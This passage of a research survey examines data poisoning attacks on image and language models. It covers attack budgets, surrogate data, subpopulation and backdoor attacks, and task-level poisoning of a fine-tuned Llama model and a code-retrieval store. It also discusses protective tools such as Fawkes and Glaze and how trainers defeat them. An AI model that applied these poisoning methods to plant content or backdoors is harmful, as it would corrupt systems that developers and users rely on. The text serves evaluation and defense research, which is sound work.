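Sleeper Agent may have scored low because 25 poisons are too few for it. Souri and colleagues reported 85% success on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, so the low scores don't mean that data from every class are useless. The last column shows that an attacker who can use wrong labels without being caught hardly needs Narcissus on CIFAR-10, though the fixed trigger failed on the other two datasets.

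Narcissus also worked fairly well with a poorer surrogate. When the surrogate was trained only on the public images, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 86%. Zeng and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three convolutional architectures as surrogate and victim, and the lowest success rate was 82%.

The attacker in these experiments still knew a good deal about the victim's data. The attacker computed the pattern on the victim's own target-class images, not just similar ones. That is realistic if the class is the attacker's own face, but less so if it is "bird". The public images for the CIFAR-10 attack came from Tiny-ImageNet, which Zeng and colleagues say shares no classes with CIFAR-10. However, Tiny-ImageNet has a bullfrog class and CIFAR-10 has a frog class, so the datasets may be separate only in their class names.

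The attack's success may also depend on how varied the class is. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the attack did so well on PubFig partly because faces vary less than general photographs. The marketplace's "allowed" class contains everything from shoes to lamps, so it may be much harder to find one pattern that represents them all. The seller would also have to add the pattern to the knife photograph before uploading it.

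Evading detection also raises the attacker's poisoning budget. A detector that looks for fine-grained noise caught every Narcissus poison. It caught only 59% when the attack used a smoother pattern, but Zeng and colleagues report that version's 90% success rate at a budget of 0.8% of the training data, or 400 images instead of 25.

### Steering a model to chosen weights

An attacker who has the clean data can aim for a particular model. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, the attacker chooses the weights the victim should end up with, then keeps adding poisons without fixing their number in advance. The paper proves that, for models with suitable regularization and a convex loss (meaning that training can't get stuck in a false minimum), the model trained on the clean data plus the poisons approaches the chosen weights as the number of poisons grows. A second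 theorem gives a minimum number of poisons needed to reach a given set of weights.

A simplified calculation shows why there has to be a minimum. As in gradient canceling, the poisons have to cancel the pull of the clean examples at the chosen weights. Suppose the average gradient of the *n* clean examples at those weights has length *g*, and no poison can have a gradient longer than *G*. Without regularization, the attacker needs at least

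*ng* / *G*

poisons. If *g* is 0.02, *G* is 1 and there are 10,000 clean examples, that makes 200. With 40,000 clean examples it makes 800, so an attacker who guessed 10,000 would stop far too early.

An attacker who has the clean dataset can retrain the model after adding each poison and measure how far it still is from the target. If they have only a surrogate dataset, they must estimate *n*, *g* and the direction of the pull, and the proof no longer guarantees anything about the victim's model.

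### The same percentage in datasets of different sizes

In this formula, as in the midpoint classifier, only the share of poison matters, since 200 poisons for 10,000 clean examples is the same ratio as 800 for 40,000. Neural networks behave less predictably. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share of CIFAR-10 at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000, using each attack's original setup:

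| Attack | 5 poisons in 500 images | 50 in 5,000 | 200 in 20,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 76% | 78% |
| Convex Polytope | 100% | 88% | 76% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 4% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 56% | 53% |

The attacks show no consistent trend. The reported error margins imply only about 50 trials for the first three attacks, but the biggest changes are much too large to be due to chance.

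Schwarzschild and colleagues don't explain the differences. For Convex Polytope, the reason may be the same as in the dog-and-fish experiment. The last layer of a ResNet-18 receives 512 features, which is enough to fit every poison among 500 images but probably not among 50,000. In the clean-label backdoor test, the whole network is trained from scratch, and the sudden rise may have happened because the network needs a few hundred examples to learn the trigger, whatever their share of the training set.

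They repeated the test in the common setup of their benchmark, with a frozen extractor that the attacker holds, and again found no general trend. A separate test changed the number of poisons without changing the size of the dataset. Together the two tests show that the number of poisons is no better than the percentage as a measure of the budget:

| Budget | Share poisoned | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
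|---|---|---|---|
| 25 poisons in 2,500 images | 1% | 22% | 33% |
| 250 poisons in 2,500 images | 10% | 93% | 49% |
| 250 poisons in 25,000 images | 1% | 14% | 2% |

An attacker who sends 250 poisons without knowing the dataset's size could therefore have either a 93% or a 14% chance of success.

The overall percentage also doesn't show how much of the target class the attacker poisons. In the Narcissus experiments, 0.05% of CIFAR-10 was 0.5% of the bird images, because CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class. In Tiny-ImageNet, which has 500 images per class, 0.05% of the dataset was 10% of the target class. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that with 1,000 classes, an attacker who poisons a tenth of one class controls only 0.01% of the data.

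A usable description of a budget therefore gives the number of poisons, the size of the clean dataset and the size of the class that receives the poisons. (Whether the count or the share matters more for language models is a separate question.)

### How to split the data

To test an attacker who lacks the victim's data, an evaluator should divide the data before training any model. With 60,000 images, for example, the victim could get 25,000 and the attacker another 25,000, using 20,000 to train surrogates and 5,000 to measure damage. The remaining 10,000 would be used for the targets and the final accuracy test. The final test needs its own images because, as Muñoz-González and colleagues note, the attacker's validation error is a biased estimate of the true damage once the attacker has optimized the poisons against that error.

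The attacker can make the poisons from their own images. The victim's training set then contains the altered versions but not the originals, and the attacker and victim share no clean examples.

A random split isn't enough when examples come in groups. In video data like that of Chen and colleagues, two frames from the same second are nearly identical. An evaluator should split such data by person, or at least by video, and split scraped data by website or date.

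Pretrained models can reintroduce overlap when the victim fine-tunes on images from the pretraining dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues criticize the original tests of feature collision, Convex Polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor for this. They retested the attacks on ResNet-18 extractors pretrained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 16%. But the 92% came from a different, smaller network. Compared with a ResNet-18 pretrained on overlapping data, success rose for all three attacks: from 4% to 16% for feature collision, from 18% to 25% for the hidden-trigger backdoor and from 88% to 100% for Convex Polytope. Other training settings also changed, so this doesn't prove that overlap protects the victim, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that it always helps the attacker.

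An evaluator can measure how much an attack weakens without the victim's clean data by repeating it with the same targets, victim and number of poisons, changing only the data the attacker has. The attacker first gets the victim's own clean data, then a sample of the same size from the same source, then only data from the target class, and finally a dataset from elsewhere. The first two datasets are the same size because an attacker with less data may do worse for that reason alone. To test how the attack performs when the attacker doesn't know the size of the victim's dataset, the evaluator can add the finished poisons to clean datasets half as large and twice as large as the one the attacker planned for.

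## When the attacker cannot foresee the exact target input

The seller in the marketplace example lacks the company's data but has the exact photograph that the model must get wrong, because they will upload it themselves. Many attackers don't know the exact input in advance. Someone who wants a luggage scanner to pass a particular suitcase can photograph the suitcase, but the scanner will see it from another angle and next to other bags. Someone who wants a model to misjudge a rival's next report can't see the text because it hasn't been written yet. And an attacker targeting a chatbot's answers about a product can't predict exactly how users will word their questions.

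Researchers usually test targeted attacks on image classifiers with the same image they used to compute the poison, which assumes that the attacker knows the image in advance. Cinà and colleagues point out that earlier work left this assumption unstated, and that such attacks shouldn't be expected to work on other inputs, even those from the same class.

### The flipped-target test

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how much poisoning attacks depend on the exact target image. They made feature collision and Convex Polytope poisons in the usual way, then ran the trained model on a mirror image of the target. Each figure comes from 100 trials.

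| Attack | Exact target image | Mirrored target image |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 7% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 40% |

They didn't run this test on the two backdoor attacks, which have no single target image to mirror.

The earlier dog-and-fish calculation helps explain the drop. In that example, a crop that moved the poison's features by 8 could undo the attack. Mirroring the target moves the target's features instead, and this can widen the gap between target and poison just as much.

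The two attacks were tested in different setups, so the table doesn't show that Convex Polytope is inherently less sensitive to the exact image. The feature-collision victim retrained every layer, and each of the 50 poisons in its data contained a faint copy of the unmirrored target. The Convex Polytope victim retrained only its last layer, on data that included five poisons.

Schwarzschild and colleagues couldn't take new photographs of the objects in CIFAR-10, so they treat the mirrored results as an upper bound on what an attacker could expect with a real object. The true success rate could be higher, because a photograph taken from a few degrees to the left may differ less from the original than a mirror image does. Also, neither victim network had trained with random flips, which teach a network to treat an image and its mirror image alike. With that training, a working poison might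 carry over better to the mirror image, although flips and crops also weakened both attacks on the exact image. The test is good evidence that these attacks depend on the exact picture, but it doesn't measure how often they would succeed on new photographs of a real object.

### Several photographs of one object

An attacker who can photograph the object in advance can use several pictures of it. Aghakhani and colleagues adapted Bullseye Polytope, an attack that centers the poisons around the target in feature space, to do this. They replaced the target's features, fᵢ(t), with the average features of *N* photographs, (1/*N*) Σₙ fᵢ(tₙ), where tₙ is photograph n.

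Suppose there is only one feature, and its values in five views of a turning car are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The attacker has two poisons 10 apart. If they are centered on the first view, at −4 and 6, they surround the views at 1, 3 and 5 but miss those at 7 and 9. If they are centered on the average of all five views, at 0 and 10, they surround every view without extra poisons. But if the feature ran from 1 to 21, no two poisons 10 apart could surround every view.

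Aghakhani and colleagues tested this on a set of car pictures taken every 3 or 4 degrees around a full circle. The attack aimed to make the model classify a car as a frog. They made the test harder for the attacker by using only the 14 of 20 cars that clean models recognized more than 90% of the time, and by avoiding "ship" as the wrong label because models often confused these cars with ships anyway.

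With five evenly spaced photographs and five poisons, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on about 50% of unseen views when the victim's extractor stayed frozen. This was over 16 percentage points better than with one photograph, which implies a success rate of about a third with one. When the victim retrained every layer, using five photographs instead of one added 12 points. Convex Polytope also benefits from extra photographs, but with five it did 14 points worse than Bullseye Polytope.

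Many of the unseen views were easy, however. Five evenly spaced photographs are 72 degrees apart, so no unseen view is more than 36 degrees from one of the attacker's photographs, and some are only 3 or 4 degrees away. The pictures also differ mainly in angle, so the 50% result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a car photographed in the rain or half hidden behind a truck.

### Attacking a whole group of inputs

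An attacker who can't photograph the object, or who cares more about a type of input than about one object, can target a group of similar inputs. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and has other data from the same source, but not the victim's training set or weights.

The attacker can define the target group in two ways. FeatureMatch groups data points by known attributes, for example everyone in a census dataset with the same education, race and gender. ClusterMatch doesn't need known attributes, because the attacker runs their own data through a surrogate network and sorts the resulting features into clusters, usually 100. In both cases, the attacker then takes members of the chosen group from their own data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the victim's training set.

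Jagielski and colleagues measure two effects:

target damage = (error on the group after poisoning) − (error on the group before),

collateral damage = (error on everything else after poisoning) − (error on everything else before).

Jagielski and colleagues test their attack on examples that the attacker never had. An earlier attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to make a model misclassify green cars, but targeted a fixed set of pictures. Jagielski and colleagues criticize them for not checking whether the attack worked on other green cars.

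The table shows the average damage to the five worst-hit clusters when the attacker added as many poisons as the group had clean training examples.

| Data and victim | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network trained from scratch | 32.7 points | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 with every layer retrained | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Faces, VGG-16 with only the last layer retrained | 13.2 points | 0.3 points |
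| Faces, VGG-16 with every layer retrained | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Film reviews, BERT with only the last parts retrained | 2.9 points | −0.3 points |
| Film reviews, BERT with every block retrained | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |

How far the damage spreads depends on whether the model can separate the targeted group from other inputs. The midpoint classifier can't, because it has only one threshold. To make it mislabel B inputs around 8, an attacker has to move the threshold above 8, which also makes it mislabel every B input between 5 and 8. A large neural network can draw a boundary around one cluster without changing how it labels nearby inputs. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that this may be why the attack did more damage to the larger models.

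These figures describe the five clusters where the attack did the most damage, not typical ones. The researchers picked them after seeing the test results, and a CIFAR-10 cluster has only about 100 test images, so some clusters probably made the list partly by chance. For the film reviews, they tested only a sample of the clusters, which may be one reason the damage there looks smaller. Groups also differ in how easy they are to attack. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* relies mostly on flipped labels, but *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found wide differences between groups in census data even with stronger attacks.

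An attacker with a particular group in mind therefore can't rely on getting these results. When there were twice as many poisons as clean group members, accuracy fell by an average of 19 points for the five worst-hit attribute groups in the face data and 34 points for the five worst-hit clusters. Part of this gap may arise because the five worst were picked from 100 clusters but from at most 20 combinations of race and age. In the census data, the model's accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

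Not knowing the architecture made a big difference too. When the attacker formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with a ResNet-50 and the victim was a VGG-16, target damage fell by about three quarters, from 61.6 points to 15.7, probably for the same reason that feature collision often fails on an unknown extractor. Halving or doubling the number of poisons left damage at about 16 points. Jagielski and colleagues correctly conclude that knowing the architecture is helpful but not necessary.

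The attack also needs mislabeled poisons, and on CIFAR-10 it took about 180 per group among 25,000 clean images. Clean-label attacks have trouble covering so many inputs. Jagielski and colleagues ran Witches' Brew with 30 target images at once and a budget of 500 poisons. It succeeded on 7% of the targets when they were chosen at random from one class and on 13% when they came from a single cluster. With a single target, the same attack has succeeded 45% to 90% of the time on ResNet-18. The attacker in the 30-target experiment also knew every target image, so success on unseen members of the cluster would probably be even lower.

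### Using a trigger

A backdoor attacker doesn't have to foresee the input, but must be able to add the trigger to it. For example, the owner of a suitcase can stick a trigger patch on it, but someone who wants a model to misjudge a rival's report usually can't edit the report.

Partial control may not be enough. Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the size of the patch in CIFAR-10 images, which measure 32 × 32 pixels:

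| Attack | 3 × 3 patch | 5 × 5 patch | 8 × 8 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 20% | 33% | 69% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 97% | 100% |

An 8 × 8 patch covers a sixteenth of the picture, so it would be hard to hide on a suitcase. A physical trigger also looks different from different angles, as the tests with real glasses showed, so an attacker who uses one still has to plan for some variation in the input.

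### Prompts in other words

Attackers of language models also cannot foresee the exact wording of a request. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies attacks on a whole task, such as writing a short verse. Each poison pairs a request for that kind of text with a response that contains what the attacker wants to plant, such as a place name. There is no trigger, so any request for a verse should make the model produce the planted content.

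They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 108 times, each time on 1,000 clean examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They counted an attack as successful if at least 60% of the resulting model's responses to the target task contained the planted content.

| Prompts | Median share with planted content | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 59% | 52 of 108 |
| Paraphrased | 47% | 36 of 108 |

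Rewording the prompts weakened these attacks much less than mirroring the target weakened feature collision. The poisons contained many different requests for the same task, so the model had some chance to learn the task and not just one wording. But the clean data contained no examples of the target task, so nothing in them contradicted the poisons. The attacks might be less effective against a developer whose clean data include hundreds of ordinary verses.

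Models can also generalize from the content an attacker plants. In *PoisonForge* (2026), the benchmark on which Sun and colleagues based their attacks, ten poisoned examples mentioned seven different years. The poisoned models mentioned 39 different years on average, and 82% of the years in their output had not appeared in the poisons. With people's names, however, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

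*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) tested an attack that puts malicious code into a collection the model searches before it answers, rather than into its training data. Paraphrasing made almost no difference, as 79 of 85 attacks worked with the original programming queries and 78 with reworded ones. The model receives the top three search results, and the malicious code always stayed among them, even though it matched the reworded queries a little less closely. Poisoned training data has no similar allowance for a weaker match, so this result is little evidence of whether it would survive rewording.

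### Holding out views and wordings

An evaluator should make the poisons with one set of views or wordings and test the attack on another. Reporting success on both sets is useful because the difference in success shows how much the attack depends on knowing the exact input.

The held-out inputs should differ from the attacker's as much as real inputs would. For a physical object, this means holding out all the photographs of one side, or all those from one camera, instead of every second photograph. For prompts, the evaluator can ask different people to write the attacker's set and the held-out set. Even the seller's knife photograph needs a few variants, since the marketplace may crop or compress it after upload.

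Even a clean model will misclassify some held-out inputs. If it misclassifies 20% of the tilted views and the poisoned model misclassifies 50%, the poison accounts for only 30 percentage points. An evaluator who wants to report the most vulnerable groups should choose them on one set of examples and measure the damage on another, so that chance results don't inflate the figures.

Extra pictures of one object, like repeated runs on one target, may add little precision. The Bullseye Polytope test uses about 1,400 views of only 14 cars, so its results could be little more precise than those from 14 trials.

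## Protective poisons and models trained later

Protective poisons are changes people make to their own data so that models trained on it without consent learn badly. Someone may post photographs with faint changes meant to stop a face recognition company from identifying them, or an illustrator may alter a portfolio so that an image generator can't copy its style. Technically, the person who alters the data is the attacker, and the trainer's model is the victim.

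The seller in the marketplace example needs only next month's model to fail. A face stays recognizable for many years, so someone who poisons photos of their face for protection needs the poison to work against every model trained on those photos during that time.

When people say that a protective tool works, they may mean that it transfers across today's models, that it survives ordinary processing such as compression, or that it will work on future models. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't support the others.

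### What the tools do to a picture

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, add noise that makes a picture too easy to learn from. For images x with labels y, they solve

min over θ of the average of [min over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)],

where f is a surrogate with weights θ, L is its loss and δ is the noise, which can change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255. They train the surrogate for a few steps, adjust the noise so that the surrogate finds the images even easier, and repeat. Most poisoners try to increase a loss, but here both steps reduce it.

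The reasoning is that a network learns mainly from its mistakes. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label, and one training example pushes that label's score up with a strength of 1 − p. At p = 0.5 the push is 0.5. At p = 0.99 it is only 0.01, so the network learns very little from the picture. (The noise also acts as a shortcut that predicts the label.)

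Face cloaks work differently. A face recognition system often stores labeled pictures, turns each into features, and gives a new photograph the name on the stored picture with the closest features. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) alters a user's picture, much as in feature collision, so that its features in a surrogate model resemble those of a picture of someone else.

Suppose a face recognition system uses only one feature. Alice's ordinary photographs have the value 2, her cloaked ones have 9, and Bob's have 4. A street camera takes a new photograph of Alice, which also has the value 2. Bob's pictures are 2 away and Alice's cloaked ones are 7 away, so the system identifies her as Bob. If Bob weren't in the database and the next closest person were at −8, the system would still identify her as Alice. Shan and colleagues found this effect in a real test, where protection rose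 from 68% with two people in the model to more than 99% with over six.

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) alters a picture so that its features are as far as possible from the original's, rather than close to another person's. It does this in four surrogate models at once, for both the altered picture and a blurred copy of it. A penalty on visible changes keeps the picture presentable.

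Artists' protective tools target models that generate images. A forger usually fine-tunes such a model on a few of an artist's pictures. *Glaze* (2023) presents a tool that copies each artwork in another style, such as Van Gogh's, then slightly alters the original so that its features match the copy's. Both show the same subject, so most of the alteration affects style. *Nightshade* (2023) describes a tool meant to spoil what a model learns about particular prompts. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) explains that Nightshade corrupts the link between a concept in words and its appearance in pictures.

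Each method depends on some guess about the trainer:

| Method | What it assumes about the trainer |
|---|---|
| Unlearnable examples | The model learns a class from altered pictures, with few or no clean ones of that class |
| Fawkes | The system tracks many people and holds mostly cloaked pictures of the user |
| LowKey | The system compares new photographs with stored ones, using features similar to the surrogates' |
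| Glaze | The forger fine-tunes a generator whose features are similar to the surrogate's |
| Nightshade | The model learns what words mean from scraped pictures and their captions |

### Transfer across today's models

Unlearnable examples transfer well between similar networks. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to make noise for each CIFAR-10 image, then trained four convolutional networks on the altered images. Accuracy fell from 91–95% to 19–29%. When they gave every image in a class the same noise, accuracy fell to 13–17%. Noise made from ImageNet pictures of similar classes also worked on CIFAR-10, so the user doesn't need the trainer's data.

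Their face experiment is closer to real use. They protected 50 of 10,575 people, using a surrogate with a different architecture and photographs from another dataset. The trained model recognized the protected people in 16% of new photographs and everyone else in 86%. In the same setting, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports 8%, with noise computed on a model already trained on faces from that dataset.

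But this model had learned each person as a separate class. When Huang and colleagues used its features to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, it still did well on the protected people, because it had learned to distinguish faces by training on the other 10,525 people. This shows that a few protected users can't stop a company from building a good feature extractor. It doesn't show how well a system would match a street photograph to a stored picture with noise in it, because all the photographs in the test were clean.

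Fawkes gave perfect protection when the user and the tracker had the same feature extractor, but ordinary cloaks shifted the features much less in a different extractor. Shan and colleagues therefore trained their surrogate extractors to resist small distortions, which made the cloaks less specific to one network. Protection was then at least 95% for every pairing of four extractors, and 100% when the tracker trained a model from scratch.

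They also uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one co-author to three commercial services and tested the services on 32 uncloaked ones. The improved cloaks worked every time on all three services. The ordinary cloaks worked 100% of the time on Microsoft Azure, 34% on Amazon Rekognition and 0% on Face++.

Cherepanova and colleagues got very different results when they tested Fawkes against their own tool. They protected 100 people in a collection of 530. This is how often the services still found the right person:

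| Protection | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, 50 closest matches | Azure, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Neither paper fully explains the conflict over Fawkes. The larger database should have helped Fawkes, if anything. But the original test covered only one person, and the services may have changed between the tests. LowKey's developers stood to benefit from a poor result for a rival tool, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who had no tool of their own in the comparison, also found that the first release of Fawkes barely transferred. The independent results therefore deserve more weight.

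The middle column matters because the police may be content with a list of 50 suspects. A tool that only moves the right name from first place to third gives little protection from such a search.

LowKey's success depended on using several surrogates. When tested against one network, a cloak built on a single 50-layer network left the right person among the 50 closest matches 53% of the time. With a cloak built on all four surrogates, this happened at most 5.5% of the time on any of the eight networks tested. However, four of those eight were the surrogates themselves, and all eight had trained on the same photographs, so the commercial services are a better test.

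*Glaze* reports that artists rated its protection successful 93–97% of the time on two image generators. Without Glaze, the figure was about 4% for Stable Diffusion and 30% for the other generator, which was worse at copying styles. In these first tests, the artist's surrogate and the forger's model had the same feature extractor, so the results provide little evidence of how well the protection transfers to an unfamiliar one.

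### Ordinary processing and ordinary training

LowKey's cloaks still worked well after compression. When the researchers saved the cloaked pictures as JPEG files, Amazon had the right person among its 50 closest matches 3.8% of the time, up from 2.4% before. Including the blurred copy in the calculation also helped when a system blurred every picture before comparing it. The closest match was then correct at most 1% of the time, compared with 13–23% for cloaks made without the blurred copy.

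Large photographs were harder to protect. In a test with full-size pictures of ten people, Amazon's 50 closest matches included the right person 32.5% of the time even at LowKey's strongest setting, and 94.5% at its weakest. Cherepanova and colleagues think this is because a service's unknown steps for finding, aligning and shrinking a face affect large pictures more. Users who post full-size photographs are therefore likely to get less protection than the table shows.

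Ordinary augmentation weakened unlearnable examples but did not defeat them. The best of four kinds raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 58.5%. Adversarial training, in which the trainer distorts each picture to maximize the current model's error, raised it to about 79%, even though the protective noise was slightly stronger.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative test of protections for artists in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested the tools Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated images for ten prompts. Five people then compared the style and quality of each image with those of an image from a model trained on the unprotected originals.

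Their success rate is the share of judgments that favored the image made from protected art. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked almost perfectly.

Hönig and colleagues first tested the protection without trying to get around it. The rate with Glaze was still 30%, whereas Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. The main difference seems to have been the fine-tuning script. Hönig and colleagues used a standard public one, while Glaze's developers used one with a different software library, model and settings. An artist can't control which script a forger uses.

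They then tried four methods that used existing image tools or changed how the forger's model generated pictures. The most effective brought the median rate to about 40% or more for each of the three tools. It worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

These figures are close to but not exactly 50%, so the typical artist probably kept a little protection. A forger could do better by trying all four methods and choosing the best image each time. Images chosen this way beat those from the model trained on unprotected art. Part of that advantage comes from having four attempts instead of one, but a real forger could also make four attempts.

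The judges were paid online workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Artists might notice differences that the workers missed. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary people also buy art. That is a fair point about lost sales, but it doesn't show whether an expert would mistake the copy for the artist's work.

Protection also varied widely between artists. The least vulnerable were often those whose style the model copied badly even from unprotected pictures. Glaze and similar tools gave artists no way to check how vulnerable they were. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) tries to predict how much protection an artist will get and tailor it to them.

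### The trainer can wait

Even a tool that passed all these tests might fail against a later model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue this by comparing two games. In the static game, which most experiments measure, the user publishes altered pictures, the trainer trains one model, and the user wins if the model fails. In the dynamic game, the user publishes more pictures in each round and the trainer keeps all the old ones. A trainer who finds a method in 2026 that resists the alterations used in 2021 can train on the 2021 pictures and ignore everything the user has posted since.

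They therefore reject the idea of an arms race, in which the user could answer the new method with a better cloak. A better cloak protects only new pictures, and the trainer already has enough old ones. Faces change slowly enough that a system can recognize someone at 30 from pictures taken at 20.

In the one-feature example, a later extractor might still give Alice's ordinary photographs the value 2 and Bob's the value 4, but give her cloaked ones the value 3. The new photograph of Alice, at 2, would then be closer to her cloaked photographs than to Bob's, so the system would identify her.

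A cloak has to work against every new model, because the trainer needs only one model that succeeds. If a cloak had an 80% chance of working against each new model, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of working against all of the next five. Real models resemble one another, so the chances aren't independent and the true figure would probably be higher, but it would still fall with each new kind of model.

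Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument on photographs of 530 celebrities. One celebrity at a time cloaked all their stored pictures, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 celebrities. Against an older extractor called WebFace, the cloaks of Fawkes and LowKey raised the system's error on that person from 8% to between 55% and 77%. Newer extractors did much better:

- The first release of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error only on WebFace, the extractor it had used as its surrogate.
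- Version 1.0 of Fawkes, from April 2021, caused 100% error on its new surrogate and also worked on several older extractors, but failed on MagFace, a face recognition model from March 2021.
- LowKey, from January 2021, worked on MagFace but caused only 16% error on a face recognition model that the researchers built from CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and text.

The face experiments show that cloaks can fail on an unfamiliar kind of model, which later models often are, but they don't show that protection wears off over time. The first release of Fawkes also failed on older models, so its problem was transferring to other models that already existed. MagFace came out a month before version 1.0 of Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey.

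The CLIP result also depended on how the model was fine-tuned. Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP more than 95% accurate on faces but removed most of its resistance to the cloaks. The researchers restored the resistance by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which lowered accuracy by a few points. A trainer who cared only about accuracy and didn't know about cloaks might have kept the vulnerable version. But a trainer worried about cloaks can run both kinds of model, and in the researchers' tests the combination was as accurate as the better one.

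A separate experiment isolates time better. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs to fool an ensemble of four models from 2015 and earlier, then tried the pictures on models from the next five years. The table shows some of the results:

| Model | Published | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
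| ResNeXt-101 | November 2016 | 79% | 15% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ResNeSt-101 | April 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| Vision transformer | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The trend supports their thesis, but they go too far in calling the alterations nearly ineffective against later models. The vision transformer still lost 26 points, and one model from 2019 did worse than one from 2018. This was also an evasion test, in which no model trained on the pictures, but it is relevant because face cloaks use the same kind of alteration.

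The timing argument requires only that some future model will resist the old cloaks and that old pictures will still be useful, so it doesn't depend on the exact rate of decline. Both conditions seem likely for faces, and an artist with a lasting style is in a similar position.

The argument is much weaker when the attacker has a short deadline. If the marketplace's next model lets the knife photograph through, the seller has what they wanted, even if a better model catches it a year later. So the failure of protective tools over time is no reason to dismiss a malicious poison aimed at one release.

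### The trainer can use the tool too

A trainer who doesn't want to wait can use the protective tools, which have to be public. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran Fawkes and LowKey on photographs of other people and trained a feature extractor to recognize each person with and without the cloaking. The extractor then recognized cloaked users it had never seen as reliably as it recognized the average person.

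Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people and tested it on pictures of 20 others. It caught 99.8% of the pictures cloaked by Fawkes or LowKey at full strength, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. Being detected could leave users worse off than if they had done nothing, because the police might take an interest in people who try to hide. A tool could add secret randomness for each user to make its cloaks harder to learn, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues regard designing one as an open problem, and it wouldn't stop a trainer who waits for a newer model.

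Artists' tools have the same weakness. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues built in 2025 to detect and remove protective changes. LightShed accurately reconstructs the changes made by several tools, including Glaze's changes and ones like Nightshade's, even after moderate further processing. The paper attributes this to the changes being more regular than the pictures that contain them. Accurate removal doesn't by itself show how well a forger can then copy the style, so the result isn't directly comparable with the ratings that Hönig and colleagues collected.

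LightShed has to learn from pictures with and without protection, which anyone with the protection tool can produce. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) claims that general-purpose image models can defeat protection without any such examples. If that is right, newer models threaten old protected pictures both because they may resist the protective changes during training and because they may help someone remove those changes beforehand.

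### What the tools' makers reply

Some developers claim only partial protection. Cherepanova and colleagues warn that LowKey doesn't work every time and that a specially built system might get around it. Shan and colleagues advise users to also limit their uncloaked pictures, for example by removing their names from friends' photographs. This matters because Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked picture was enough to break the protection. In the one-feature example, an uncloaked picture of Alice at 2.5 would be the closest match to the new photograph, whatever her other pictures looked like.

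*Glaze* argues for partial protection on different grounds. A forger needs a convincing copy, and even a small shift in style may spoil it, for example by adding thick Van Gogh brushstrokes to a realistic portrait. This is plausible, but it depends on people noticing the difference, and in tests by Hönig and colleagues they often didn't.

Glaze's developers also objected to an earlier study of a method for removing the tool's protection. They said that the study relied on automatic scores instead of human judges, and that the method did little to remove protection for contemporary artists whose work the base model hadn't already learned. Hönig and colleagues designed their study to meet both objections.

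Developers can also release new versions. Hönig and colleagues told the makers about their findings before publishing them. Glaze 2.0 and an updated Mist came out after the user study but didn't stop the methods, so Glaze's developers released version 2.1 to protect against them specifically. But a new version doesn't change the pictures that users have already posted. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked half of a user's pictures with the first release of Fawkes and half with version 1.0, the error on version 1.0's own surrogate was 6%, compared with 100% when version 1.0 had cloaked them all.

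A tool might still be worthwhile even if it only makes scraping more expensive. *Nightshade* presents its attack as a way to push model developers toward paying for licensed pictures, which doesn't require any one picture to stay poisonous forever. Newer tools such as FastProtect need less computation to protect pictures, so more people could use them.

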